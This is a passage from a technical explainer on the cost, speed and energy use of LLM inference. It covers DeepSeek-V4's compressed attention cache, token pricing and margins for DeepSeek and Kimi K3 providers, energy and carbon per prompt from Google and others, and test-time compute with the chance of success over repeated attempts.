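Both types also attend to the last 128 tokens in uncompressed form. Recent tokens tend to matter most, and a token could not otherwise attend to earlier tokens in its own unfinished group.

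An entry that the indexer skips stays in the cache, where a later token can still select it, but merging loses information permanently. Once the layer has averaged four tokens and they are more than 128 tokens back, it cannot recover their individual keys and values. When a model processes a long contract, the layer may therefore have only an imprecise record of an exact figure even if the indexer finds the right clause, though other layers may have preserved the figure in another form.

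### How much DeepSeek-V4 saves

DeepSeek estimates that at one million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOPs per token and 10% of the KV cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. The reduction is larger relative to ordinary attention, because V3.2 already attended only to selected tokens. A 61-layer model with eight key-value heads of the usual size would need about 250 GB of cache for a million tokens. DeepSeek puts V4's cache at roughly 2% of that, or 5 GB, and counting the cache entries implied by its published settings gives about the same result.

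The 27% figure is harder to check. DeepSeek counts operations in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", which gives less weight to lower-precision operations, so part of the saving comes from using fewer bits rather than doing less arithmetic. The figure also applies only to very long contexts. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and V3.2 has 37 billion, so before counting attention, V4-Pro needs about a third more arithmetic per token. On a short prompt, it may well need more compute than V3.2.

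Speed measurements support the claim that context length now matters little. The developers of SGLang, an open-source serving program, worked with DeepSeek to support the model at its release in April 2026. Their report, LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0*, says that decode for a single request on B200 GPUs slowed from 199 to 180 tokens per second as the context grew from 4,000 to 900,000 tokens. The same growth would lower the limit that memory bandwidth sets on Llama 70B's decode speed on eight H100s by about two thirds. The test also used speculative decoding, which produced about 2.5 tokens per pass, so the methods work together.

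Selection also saves memory. Since each token uses so few of the four-to-one entries, the server can keep most of them in the computer's main memory and fetch them when the indexer selects them. LMSYS reports that this increases throughput for long contexts by up to three times. It does not help the heavily compressed layers, because they read every entry for every token.

### What the compression may lose

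DeepSeek tested the model on two benchmarks with one million tokens of context. In MRCR, the model must retrieve particular items from a long conversation with many similar ones. In CorpusQA, it must answer questions about a large collection of documents, a task DeepSeek considers closer to real use.

| Model | MRCR, 1M tokens | CorpusQA, 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
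| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum reasoning | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 44.7 | 35.6 |

The model can clearly use very long contexts, so the compression keeps most of the information it needs. But DeepSeek describes retrieval as highly stable only up to 128K tokens, with a visible decline after that. On a version of MRCR with eight similar items to tell apart, Hugging Face's article reports accuracy above 0.82 up to 256K tokens and 0.59 at one million. The 83.5 in the table must come from a different version or scoring method, and the eight-item result is the better guide to performance when details matter.

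Neither benchmark shows how much of the decline comes from compression, because models with ordinary attention also get worse on long inputs, and the three models in the table differ in size, data and training. A fair test would require training two otherwise identical models, one with compression and one with full attention, which would be very expensive at this scale. In the closest comparison, between DeepSeek's own base models, V4-Pro scored 51.5 on LongBench-V2, a set of long-document tasks, and V3.2 scored 40.2. This makes a severe loss from compression unlikely, but V4-Pro is also larger and has newer training data.

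In the last row of the table, V4-Pro's scores fall by nearly half without a reasoning phase, so its good results depend on generating many extra tokens before the answer. Those extra tokens offset some of the savings per token.

### Distilling into a smaller model

A provider can also serve a smaller model trained by distillation, in which a student model learns to match a larger teacher model's probabilities for the next token. These probabilities give the student more information than ordinary text does. A sentence that ends in "hot" shows only that "hot" was possible, but teacher probabilities of 0.6 for "hot", 0.3 for "salty" and 0.1 for "loud" also show that "salty" was a reasonable choice and "loud" a poor one. If an 8-billion-parameter student can do the job of a 70-billion-parameter teacher, each token needs about a ninth of the arithmetic and weight memory.

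DeepSeek used distillation to merge more than ten specialist models, in fields such as mathematics and coding, into one general model, rather than to produce a smaller one. The general model generated its own text, and the training program compared the general model's probabilities with those of the relevant specialist at every token. Training the model on its own text should also reduce exposure bias.

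A small student model loses more ability on some tasks than on others, and no formula gives an upper limit on the loss. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters, about a quarter as many as Pro. DeepSeek pre-trained it separately, so it is not simply a distilled copy of Pro, but comparing the two shows what a smaller model tends to lose. With maximum reasoning, Flash scored 88.1% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, close to Pro's 90.1%. On SimpleQA-Verified, which tests recall of facts, Flash scored 34.1% and Pro scored 57.9%. A provider that tested a small model only on reasoning problems could miss most of the difference.

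## What tokens cost to produce and what they sell for

A token's production cost is what the provider spends on hardware to process it, and its list price is what the customer pays. The cost of a completed task usually matters more to the customer, and it depends on the list price, the number of tokens the task takes, and how often the model fails. Production cost, list price, and cost per task can move in different directions. For example, a model with half the price per token costs more to use if it needs three times as many tokens.

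### From hourly hardware cost to cost per token

A provider pays for hardware by the hour, even when nobody is using it. If a GPU costs C dollars per hour, processes R tokens per second when busy, and is busy for a fraction u of the time, then

cost per million tokens = 1,000,000 × C / (3,600 × R × u)

This formula, except for the utilization term u, is the one in *Cost per million tokens*, a glossary entry by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry.

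Take the 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, with 2,000 tokens of context per user. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning and running an H100 at $1.17 per hour for a very large cloud company, or $9.36 for eight. The maximum speeds worked out earlier then give these costs:

| Batch | Tokens per second, all users | Cost per million, always busy | Cost per million, busy half the time |
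|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191 | $13.61 | $27.22 |
| 32 | 5,300 | $0.49 | $0.98 |
| 300 | 23,900 | $0.11 | $0.22 |

Real costs are higher because no system reaches those speeds and the calculation leaves out prefill. Still, batching alone lowers the cost by a factor of about 125.

Fast replies are expensive because each GPU produces fewer tokens in total. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes one configuration in which raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200, so each token cost about 30 times as much to produce. Some providers now sell "fast modes" at a premium.

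### DeepSeek's published day

In early 2025, DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of serving two models, V3 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI*, the company used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800 GPUs each. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the day cost

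226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072

The models processed 608 billion input tokens, of which about 342 billion came from a cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek then calculated what it would have earned if every customer had paid R1's list prices:

| | Tokens | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,900 |
| Other input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
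| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,900 |

These rounded amounts add up to about $562,100, close to DeepSeek's own total of $562,027. Subtracting the cost from DeepSeek's total leaves $474,955, which is 545% of the cost. That percentage is a markup, though The Decoder calls it a profit margin. A margin is a share of revenue and cannot exceed 100%. The gross margin here would be 474,955 / 562,027, or about 85%.

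Actual revenue was much lower because DeepSeek charged less for V3 than for R1, gave discounts at night, and offered its website and app for free. It needed to collect only about 15% of the theoretical revenue to cover the $87,072, but that figure excludes staff, research and training. It also excludes the cost of servers when they aren't running inference. DeepSeek moved spare servers to research and training at night, but a company with no other use for them would also have paid for their idle time.

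The cost per token for the same day varies widely depending on which tokens are counted. Dividing the day's cost of $87,072 by all 776 billion tokens gives $0.11 per million tokens. Excluding cached tokens raises this to $0.20, and counting only output tokens raises it to $0.52. SemiAnalysis therefore warns readers to check which tokens a figure counts before comparing it with another.

The cost can be divided between input and output using server speeds. The Decoder reports that one server processed about 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill or generated 14,800 output tokens per second in decode. At those speeds, processing the day's input would take 95 servers and generating its output would take 131. The total of about 227 matches the published average, but only if the 73,700 includes cached tokens. On that assumption, at $16 per server-hour, input cost $0.06 per million tokens and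 output cost $0.30. Even if cached tokens took no work, uncached input cost at most $0.14 per million, less than half as much as output.

An independent test makes these speeds believable. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (LMSYS, 2025) reports a test by the developers of SGLang, who ran DeepSeek's model on 12 servers with eight H100s each. With 2,000-token prompts, each server processed 52,300 input tokens and generated 22,300 output tokens per second. The output speed is about 50% higher than DeepSeek's, although a benchmark with uniform prompts is easier to serve than a day of real traffic. The test cannot confirm the assumed rental price or how much customers paid.

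### Why output, input and cached tokens have different prices

Price lists follow these differences in cost. *Optimizing AI Inference Economics*, a conversation with SemiAnalysis published by the storage company WEKA, explains token prices by how much hardware each kind of token uses. Output tokens cost the most because decode uses the hardware less efficiently than prefill. Cached tokens skip prefill but still take up memory, so providers charge a low price for them.

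Since anyone can host an open model, many companies may sell the same one. Wickham (2026), in *How much do tokens really cost?*, lists the prices of 21 providers of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All prices in this selection are in dollars per million tokens:

| Provider | Input | Output | Cached input | Average for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer | 0.28 | 9.60 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
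| Fireworks | 2.10 | 10.50 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Moonshot AI and five others | 3.00 | 15.00 | 0.30 | 1.13 |
| Alibaba | 3.45 | 17.25 | 0.34 | 1.30 |
| AkashML | 1.20 | 14.00 | 1.20 | 1.81 |

For the last column, Wickham assumes 20 input tokens for every output token, with 95% of the input cached. AkashML charges less than Moonshot for ordinary input and output, but it is the most expensive provider for this mix because it gives no discount for cached tokens.

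Coding agents depend heavily on this discount because they send the model their whole history at every step. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* describes a request that takes 234,900 tokens from the cache, processes 1,600 new ones and generates 390. At Moonshot's prices, the cached tokens cost 7.0 cents, the new input 0.5 cents and the output 0.6 cents, for a total of 8.1 cents. Without the discount, the request would cost 71.5 cents.

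Some providers add charges for caching. Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching* lists a price for writing tokens to the cache, which can be higher than the normal input price, and an hourly storage price that only Google charges. Prefix caching saves only the work of processing the prompt, so the model still generates a new response, although *Prompt Caching* describes a cache hit as returning a stored one.

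### An estimate for Kimi K3

Wickham wanted to know whether providers sell tokens below cost, and so estimated what it would cost to serve Kimi K3 on a single server. An eight-GPU server costs about $550,000, or roughly $17,000 a month if the buyer borrows the money at 8% interest and repays it over three years. Space in a data centre, electricity and other expenses bring the total to about $23,000 a month. Wickham takes a speed of 6,000 tokens per second per GPU from SemiAnalysis, or 48,000 for the server, and assumes that the server is busy 75% of the time. A 30-day month has 2.59 million seconds, so the cost per million tokens is

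$23,000 × 1,000,000 / (48,000 × 2.59 million × 0.75) = $0.25

To find a comparable price, take 21 tokens in Wickham's coding-agent mix. Nineteen are cached input, one is new input and one is output, so at Moonshot's prices the average is

(19 × $0.30 + $3.00 + $15.00) / 21 = $1.13

The price is about 4.5 times the cost, which would be a gross margin of 78%. Wickham calls the analysis crude and used Claude to help work out the hosting costs.

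The speed is the weakest part. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 6,083 tokens per second per GPU when each user receives 50 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis measured this with AgentX, a benchmark that replays the pattern of requests from recorded coding sessions. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* reports that the median request in those sessions had 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, a ratio of about 320 to 1, compared with Wickham's 20 to 1. In the larger collection from which SemiAnalysis selected the sessions, 99% of the input came from a cache.

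The 6,083 figure almost certainly includes cached tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* says that it divides costs by total tokens and that the cache supplies most of each request. The number of users also suggests that cached tokens are counted. At 76 tokens per second per user, the page lists about seven agents running at once on B300 GPUs. Even if all seven generated text constantly, they would produce only about 530 output tokens per second, or about 1.4% of the roughly 37,000 total tokens that an eight-GPU server processes each second at that setting. A typical request has only about 1,400 new input tokens and 444 output tokens, so output would be nearly a quarter of the total if cached tokens were left out. Agents sometimes start subagents that send requests in parallel, but these could hardly explain such a large gap.

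*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) gives another example of how much caching raises these totals. After an improvement to SGLang, a different model reached 53,004 tokens per second per GPU, with 92.4% of its input read from a cache. If nearly all of those tokens were input, each GPU processed only about 4,000 new tokens per second.

Wickham's price also includes cached tokens, so counting them is not a mistake in itself. The problem is that the cost and the price assume different mixes. With the AgentX ratio of input to output and 99% of the input cached, Moonshot's prices average about $0.37 per million tokens:

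(140,596 × $0.30 + 1,420 × $3.00 + 444 × $15.00) / 142,460 = $0.37

At a cost of $0.25, this gives a gross margin of about a third. The alternative is to keep the price of $1.13 and correct the speed. A million tokens in Wickham's mix include about 15 times as many output tokens as a million in the AgentX mix, so the server would process fewer tokens per second and a million would cost more than $0.25. Nobody seems to have measured how much more.

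Utilization matters just as much. If the server were busy only 25% of the time, Wickham's cost would triple to $0.74, twice the corrected price of $0.37. But large providers can produce tokens far more cheaply than a single server can. SemiAnalysis estimates that, at 76 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost $0.14 on B300 servers and $0.036 on a GB300 NVL72, a rack that links 72 GPUs. Both figures assume full utilization and the hardware costs of a very large cloud company. At 75% utilization, the rack's cost would be about $0.05, still far below the corrected price.

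Wickham's conclusion that API prices cover the cost of serving is therefore plausible for a large, busy provider, but the 4.5-fold difference is not good evidence for it. Some small providers may well be losing money. With the AgentX mix, Wafer's prices average $0.16, less than Wickham's estimated cost.

Subscriptions are more likely to be subsidised. Wickham cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a $200 monthly plan can provide between $2,000 and $10,000 worth of tokens at list prices. Producing those tokens costs the provider less than that, but at DeepSeek's theoretical markup it would still cost between about $310 and $1,550, so the provider would lose money on a customer who used the full allowance. Customers who use only a small part of it can make up for some of that loss.

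### When inference overtakes training

The cost of serving leaves out the cost of training the model. The 2N and 6N rules imply that inference matches training in total arithmetic once a model has processed three times as many tokens in use as in training. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so inference matches pre-training after 44.4 trillion. On the day covered by the published figures, V3 and R1, which has the same number of active parameters, together processed 434 billion tokens, not counting cached ones. At that rate, they would reach 44.4 trillion in about 102 days. This estimate ignores attention between tokens and use of the models on other companies' servers.

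Inference catches up with training sooner in dollars than in FLOPs. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* gives the training cost of V3 as $5.576 million, which equals 64 days of inference at $87,072 a day. Training keeps the GPUs' arithmetic units busier than decode does, so a dollar spent on training buys more FLOPs. On these figures, a GPU-hour of inference did about 63% as much arithmetic as a GPU-hour of training. The $5.576 million excludes earlier research and experiments, and including them would push the break-even point later.

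A developer that expects heavy use can save computation overall by training a smaller model for longer. Suppose a 35-billion-parameter model trained on 8 trillion tokens performs as well as a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion. The smaller model takes twice as much computation to train, 1.68 × 10²⁴ FLOPs against 0.84 × 10²⁴, but uses 70 billion fewer FLOPs for each token it processes after training. These savings equal the extra training computation after 12 trillion tokens. The developer has to test whether the two models perform equally well.

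### Whether cheaper tokens make AI cheaper to use

If someone can recognise a failed attempt and start again, and each attempt has the same chance of success, then

cost per completed task = tokens per attempt × average price per token / success rate

A lower token price reduces this cost if the other two terms stay the same. Retrying does not help with some tasks, such as those that GPT-5 failed in every one of METR's runs, and the customer pays for every attempt without getting a result.

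The cost of producing tokens with a given model can fall quickly. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, followed DeepSeek-V4-Pro for six weeks after its release. On B200 GPUs, at 50 tokens per second per user, throughput rose from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt. The chips were the same, so the whole gain came from better software. That gain would cut the hardware cost per token by about 40%. By June, the lowest cost on GB300 racks was $0.156 per million output tokens.

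That is about half of the $0.30 from the day of data DeepSeek published, even though V4-Pro has a third more active parameters and each user received tokens more than twice as fast. The comparison is rough because the two figures are based on different hourly hardware costs and workloads.

List prices have not always fallen. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 in February 2025, and Moonshot charged $15 for Kimi K3 in November 2026. Cached input cost $0.14 per million tokens for R1 and $0.30 for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is newer and much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters, so the comparison does not show that a given level of ability has become more expensive. But customers who keep switching to recent leading models may pay more per token even while older models get cheaper.

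Tasks have also grown. The collection behind AgentX contains 613 billion tokens from 8,271 coding sessions, an average of about 74 million tokens and 412 requests per session. At $0.37 per million tokens, a session would cost about $28, about four-fifths of it for cached tokens. The true average is probably somewhat higher, because that price is based on the median reply length and a few replies are very long. A chatbot question with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply costs about 1.4 cents at the same prices, so the coding session costs around 2,000 times as much. If token prices fell by 99%, the session would still cost about 20 times as much as the question does today.

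When prices fall, a customer who keeps asking the same questions and getting replies of the same length gets the full saving. A customer who moves from questions to coding agents, or lets a model reason for longer before it answers, can end up spending more. Quilici and colleagues say that agents now dominate production traffic, so this kind of increase may be common. The higher bill may still be good value if the agent does work that would otherwise take a programmer a day.

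The $28 is also the price of a session, whether or not it completes its task. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* explains that AgentX cannot measure whether a model wrote correct code, because it replaces the original text with synthetic tokens. If half of all sessions produced a usable result, each usable result would cost $56. A model that cost 50% more per token but succeeded 90% of the time would cost about $47 per usable result, and the customer would have fewer failed attempts to check.

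## How much energy inference uses

The electricity that a token takes depends on how much power the hardware draws and how many tokens it processes in that time. One watt is one joule per second, so

energy per token = power / throughput

with power in watts, throughput in tokens per second and the result in joules. Most studies of AI use a larger unit, the watt-hour (Wh), which is 3,600 joules.

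In the SGLang developers' 2025 test of DeepSeek's model, each decode server generated 22,300 tokens per second on eight H100s. NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so eight of them draw at most 5,600 watts:

5,600 / 22,300 = 0.25 joules per output token

Prefill servers processed 52,300 tokens per second, which works out to 0.11 joules per input token if the GPUs ran at the manufacturer's power limit. A request with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply therefore takes at most 340 joules, or 0.09 Wh. The developers measured the throughput, but the GPUs may have used less power than the limit.

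Small batches raise both the energy and the cost per token. If a GPU draws the same power at any batch size, the two rise by the same factor, which was about 30 in SemiAnalysis' example of fast replies.

Energy per token can also fall without any gain in efficiency. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) points out that a longer reply spreads a request's fixed energy over more tokens. In the example above, the request takes 0.68 joules per output token, including prefill. If the reply were 2,000 tokens long, that would drop to 0.36 joules, but the whole request would take more than twice as much energy.

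Larger models need more energy per token, but sources differ on how much more. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates energy from parameter count alone, so its estimate for a model 70 times as large is 70 times as high. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) measured an increase of only 7.3 times between Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters on four H100s, probably because a tiny model leaves much of a large server unused while the server still draws power. The paper describes energy as rising faster than parameter count, but in these figures it rises more slowly.

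### Which equipment to count

GPUs are only part of a data centre. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the energy that Google's Gemini assistant used in normal service. Their figure for the median text prompt in May 2025 was 0.24 Wh, made up as follows:

| Equipment | Energy | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips (GPUs and Google's own TPUs) at work | 0.14 Wh | 0.14 Wh |
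| Ordinary processors and memory in the same servers | 0.06 Wh | 0.20 Wh |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 Wh | 0.22 Wh |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 Wh | 0.24 Wh |

The reserve machines cover breakdowns and surges in traffic. Engineers express the last row as power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. Google's average is 1.09. The International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* gives 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large facilities and 1.5 to 1.7 for older ones. In a building with a PUE of 1.6, the same prompt would take about 0.35 Wh.

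Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh to match earlier benchmarks' method. It covers only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres. The full figure is 2.4 times as high, mostly because it counts more than the chips' energy. In *TokWatt*, a database of published energy estimates, Bahi (2026) multiplied 0.10 by Google's ratio of total energy to chip energy and got only 0.17 Wh. The rest of the difference comes from how busy the machines were, which no standard multiplier can correct for.

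Neither figure includes training, users' devices or the networks outside the data centre. Both also leave out the energy needed to make the hardware, although Google's carbon figure includes an allowance for it.

### What Google's median means

Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured the energy used by whole machines. They identified every model behind the Gemini app, including small ones that classify and route prompts, and found which machines ran them. They recorded the power drawn at those machines' power supplies, added the overhead, and divided each model's total by its number of prompts over a day or longer. This is stronger evidence than an estimate from chip specifications because it reflects the actual mix of traffic and idle time. However, the data are Google's own, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

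To calculate their "median", Elsworth and colleagues ranked the models by average energy per prompt, found the model that served the prompt at the halfway point, and reported that model's average. The result is not the middle value in a list of individual prompts. Suppose an app sends 60% of prompts to a small model that uses 0.2 Wh, 30% to a medium one that uses 0.5 Wh, and 10% to a large one that uses 5 Wh. The median is 0.2 Wh, but the mean is 0.77 Wh. If the large model's prompts doubled in length and energy use, the app's total would rise by 65% and the median would stay the same.

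Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very long prompts, or prompts to little-used models, distort the mean and vary a lot over time. The median is a fair way to describe a typical prompt, but total energy is the mean multiplied by the number of prompts, and they did not report the mean.

Elsworth and colleagues report that energy per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. The reported fall implies about 7.9 Wh per median prompt in May 2024, more than twice the 3 Wh that a widely cited 2023 study estimated for ChatGPT, so Google may have started from an unusually high level. The paper's list of improvements includes distilled models such as Gemini Flash. Energy per median prompt drops sharply when that prompt moves from a large model to a small one, even if neither model has become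 more efficient.

### Carbon and water

Google estimates the median prompt's emissions at 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. About 0.023 grams come from electricity and 0.010 from other sources, including hardware manufacturing.

The electricity part depends on an accounting choice. Under market-based rules, which Google used, a company can subtract the clean energy it buys, even if its servers run on a grid that burns coal and gas. Google's 2024 average was then 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. Location-based rules use the average for the local grid, which gives 345 grams. At that rate, the prompt's total would be

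(0.24 × 345 / 1,000) + 0.010 = 0.09 grams

or nearly three times the published figure. The choice matters less for the improvement over the year. Google reports a 47-fold cut in electricity emissions per prompt, and the location-based averages for the two years imply a cut of about 35-fold, nearly all of it from lower energy use.

Google reports using 0.26 millilitres of water per prompt, about five drops. This is the water that evaporates in cooling its data centres, and Google calculated it from a company-wide average of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour. The French developer Mistral reported 45 millilitres of water and 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for a 400-token reply. Mistral's figures come from a life-cycle assessment, which normally also includes the water used to generate electricity and make hardware. Much of the 170-fold gap in water use may therefore reflect what each company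 counted.

### Other companies and open models

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh, but he did not say how the figure was obtained or what it covered. Bahi searched again in late October 2026 and still found per-query figures from only three developers, Google, OpenAI and Mistral. Mistral's figures did not include energy.

A California law may add emissions totals for some companies. According to Legal 500's *SB 253 Is Official* (2026), the first reports were due on November 10, 2026, and the state's regulator aims to publish them within 90 days. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had not published carbon reports before. The first reports under the law cover a company's own emissions and those from the power it buys. A developer that rents servers would normally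 count the emissions from their electricity as supply-chain emissions, so these reports may omit emissions from much of the inference it runs. Supply-chain reports were planned for 2027, but a federal appeals court has ruled against them.

Independent researchers can measure the energy use of open models directly. One method, described in *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), is to run each model on H100 or B200 GPUs with vLLM, wait until the batch is full, and divide the energy the GPUs use from then on by the number of tokens they generate.

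Results depend heavily on test conditions. Elsworth and colleagues compare two benchmark results for Llama 3.1 70B, about 0.28 Wh and 1.7 Wh per prompt. One benchmark processes a single request at a time, which probably explains much of the gap. The lower result is close to Google's 0.24 Wh, although the two measurements differ in what they include. Bahi found that five estimates for default chat services, including those from Google and OpenAI, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. This agreement makes a few tenths of a watt-hour plausible for a short chat reply in 2025.

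### Long reasoning and agent tasks

Estimates for heavier uses are larger and much less certain. Bahi adjusted published estimates to cover servers and cooling, and took the median for each task:

| Task | Energy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh |

Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from one study, which modelled commercial services from the outside. The agent figure comes from the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who multiplied token counts from coding-agent logs by assumed energies per token.

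The energy needed to reuse a cached token is the main unknown. Another analyst, Simon Couch, assumed that every million tokens take 1,950 Wh for output, 390 Wh for new input and 39 Wh for cached input. The coding-agent request priced earlier had 234,900 cached tokens, 1,600 new ones and 390 of output. It would take about 10.5 Wh by Couch's figures, including 9.2 Wh for the cached tokens. Hausfather assumed that a cached token takes between 1% and 25% as much energy as a new one. With that range, the same request would take between 2.3 and 24 Wh.

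Couch's figure for output is also about 16 times what the DeepSeek test implies, even after adding energy for servers and cooling in Google's proportions. The test ran under favourable conditions, and commercial models may be larger, but the gap still suggests that the agent estimates could be several times too high.

Direct measurements exist only for much smaller systems. *AgentStop* (2026) ran an agent on consumer devices with an open model of 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. Failed coding tasks used an average of 3.0 Wh, and failed web questions used 0.35 Wh. The coding tasks needed up to 50 or 60 calls to the model, so even with a small model, a failed coding task used roughly nine times as much energy as the figure Altman gave for an average query.

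### From single prompts to national totals

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts the electricity use of the world's data centres at 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or trillion watt-hours) in 2024, about 1.5% of all electricity. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030. These totals cover everything data centres do, including AI training and services such as video streaming, online banking and file storage, as well as inference.

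Nobody publishes a measurement of inference's share of data-centre electricity, but the IEA's figures allow a rough estimate. The IEA expects data centres built for AI to more than triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, to about 465 TWh, so they used at most about 155 TWh in 2025. Ritchie likewise finds in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that other data centres used more than twice as much as AI-focused ones. The IEA says AI's energy use has shifted "decisively from training to inference" but gives no percentage. If that means inference uses more than half of AI's energy, it used about 80 to 155 TWh in 2025, or 16% to 32% of the data-centre total. The true figure could lie outside this range, because ordinary data centres also run some AI and AI-focused ones do other work.

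Short chats account for very little of inference's electricity use. A billion ChatGPT messages a day, the volume OpenAI reported in December 2024, would use 0.12 TWh a year at 0.34 Wh each. To reach 80 TWh a year, every person on Earth would have to send about 80 such messages a day. Longer and heavier tasks, along with automated requests, must therefore account for most of the electricity.

Bahi offers a simple way to convert personal use into demand on the grid. If a billion people each use E watt-hours a day, their average draw in gigawatts (GW) is

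E / 24

If a billion people each received twenty short chat answers a day, the answers would use 6.8 Wh per person, an average draw of about 0.3 GW. Adding ten agent tasks per person per day, at 150 Wh each, would raise the draw to about 63 GW, close to the average power that the research firm Gartner projects for all data centres in 2026. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and the 63 GW total depends on the uncertain 150 Wh estimate.

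Efficiency gains may not reduce total energy use. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. People use AI more as tasks become cheaper, and a shift to tasks that need more energy can outweigh the savings, as it can with costs. On Bahi's figures, one agent task takes about 440 times as much energy as a short chat answer.

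Demand is also concentrated in a few places. Ritchie reports that data centres use about 5% of the electricity in the United States, more than 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia, so a load that is small worldwide can still strain a local grid.

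## Spending more computation on an answer

Inference-time compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation used to produce an answer rather than to train the model. A user or provider can increase it without changing the model's weights. The model can write out longer reasoning before it answers, or it can attempt the same question many times.

A model has to generate a long chain of reasoning in sequence, because each token depends on the ones before it, but it can generate separate attempts in parallel. On the eight H100s from the earlier example, the 70-billion-parameter model takes at least 84 seconds to generate one chain of 16,000 tokens. It can generate the same number of tokens as 32 separate 500-token answers in about three seconds by running them as a batch. However, parallel attempts cannot build on each other's results.

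### Reasoning in sequence

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through intermediate steps before giving its answer. If a user asks for 47 × 36 and the model answers at once, it has to get the first digit right in a single forward pass. If it first writes that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, each step is an easier prediction, and attention lets later tokens use the earlier results. Every forward pass goes through the same number of layers, so a model gets more steps of computation for a harder problem by writing more tokens. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write long chains and check their own work. The extra tokens can help even if the written steps don't reflect how the model reached its answer, although that mismatch matters for monitoring.

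By the 2N rule, a reply with 15,000 tokens takes 30 times as much arithmetic as one with 500, and attention over the longer context adds more. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the computation required for attention as the main constraint on longer reasoning, which is one reason the model uses a compressed cache.

Longer reasoning can partly make up for a smaller model. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash achieves reasoning results comparable to V4-Pro's when given a larger thinking budget. Excluding attention, Flash can generate about 3.8 times as many tokens as Pro with the same amount of computation. It still trails Pro on the most difficult agent tasks and on factual knowledge, since a model usually can't work out a fact it never learned, such as a date.

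### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.02 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, p = 0.02 |
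|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 228 | 99% |

A success rate of 2% is realistic for very hard problems. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database of AI attempts at open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in which 1% to 2% of attempts had succeeded. The successes were mostly on easier problems, so applying the formula to an average success rate can be misleading. If a model always solves two problems out of 100 and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 2%, but a hundred attempts at each problem still solve only two.

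Real results usually fall between these extremes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ran GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 very hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, each run solved six problems, and together they solved eight. If the model had the same one-in-eight chance of solving every problem, the two runs together should have solved about 11. The runs also used different software around the model, which, if anything, should have made their results less alike.

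### Recognising the right answer

The formula gives the chance that at least one of the n attempts is correct, but the user still has to find a correct one. If nothing distinguishes correct answers from the others, a random pick is right with probability p, which is still 2% after a hundred attempts.

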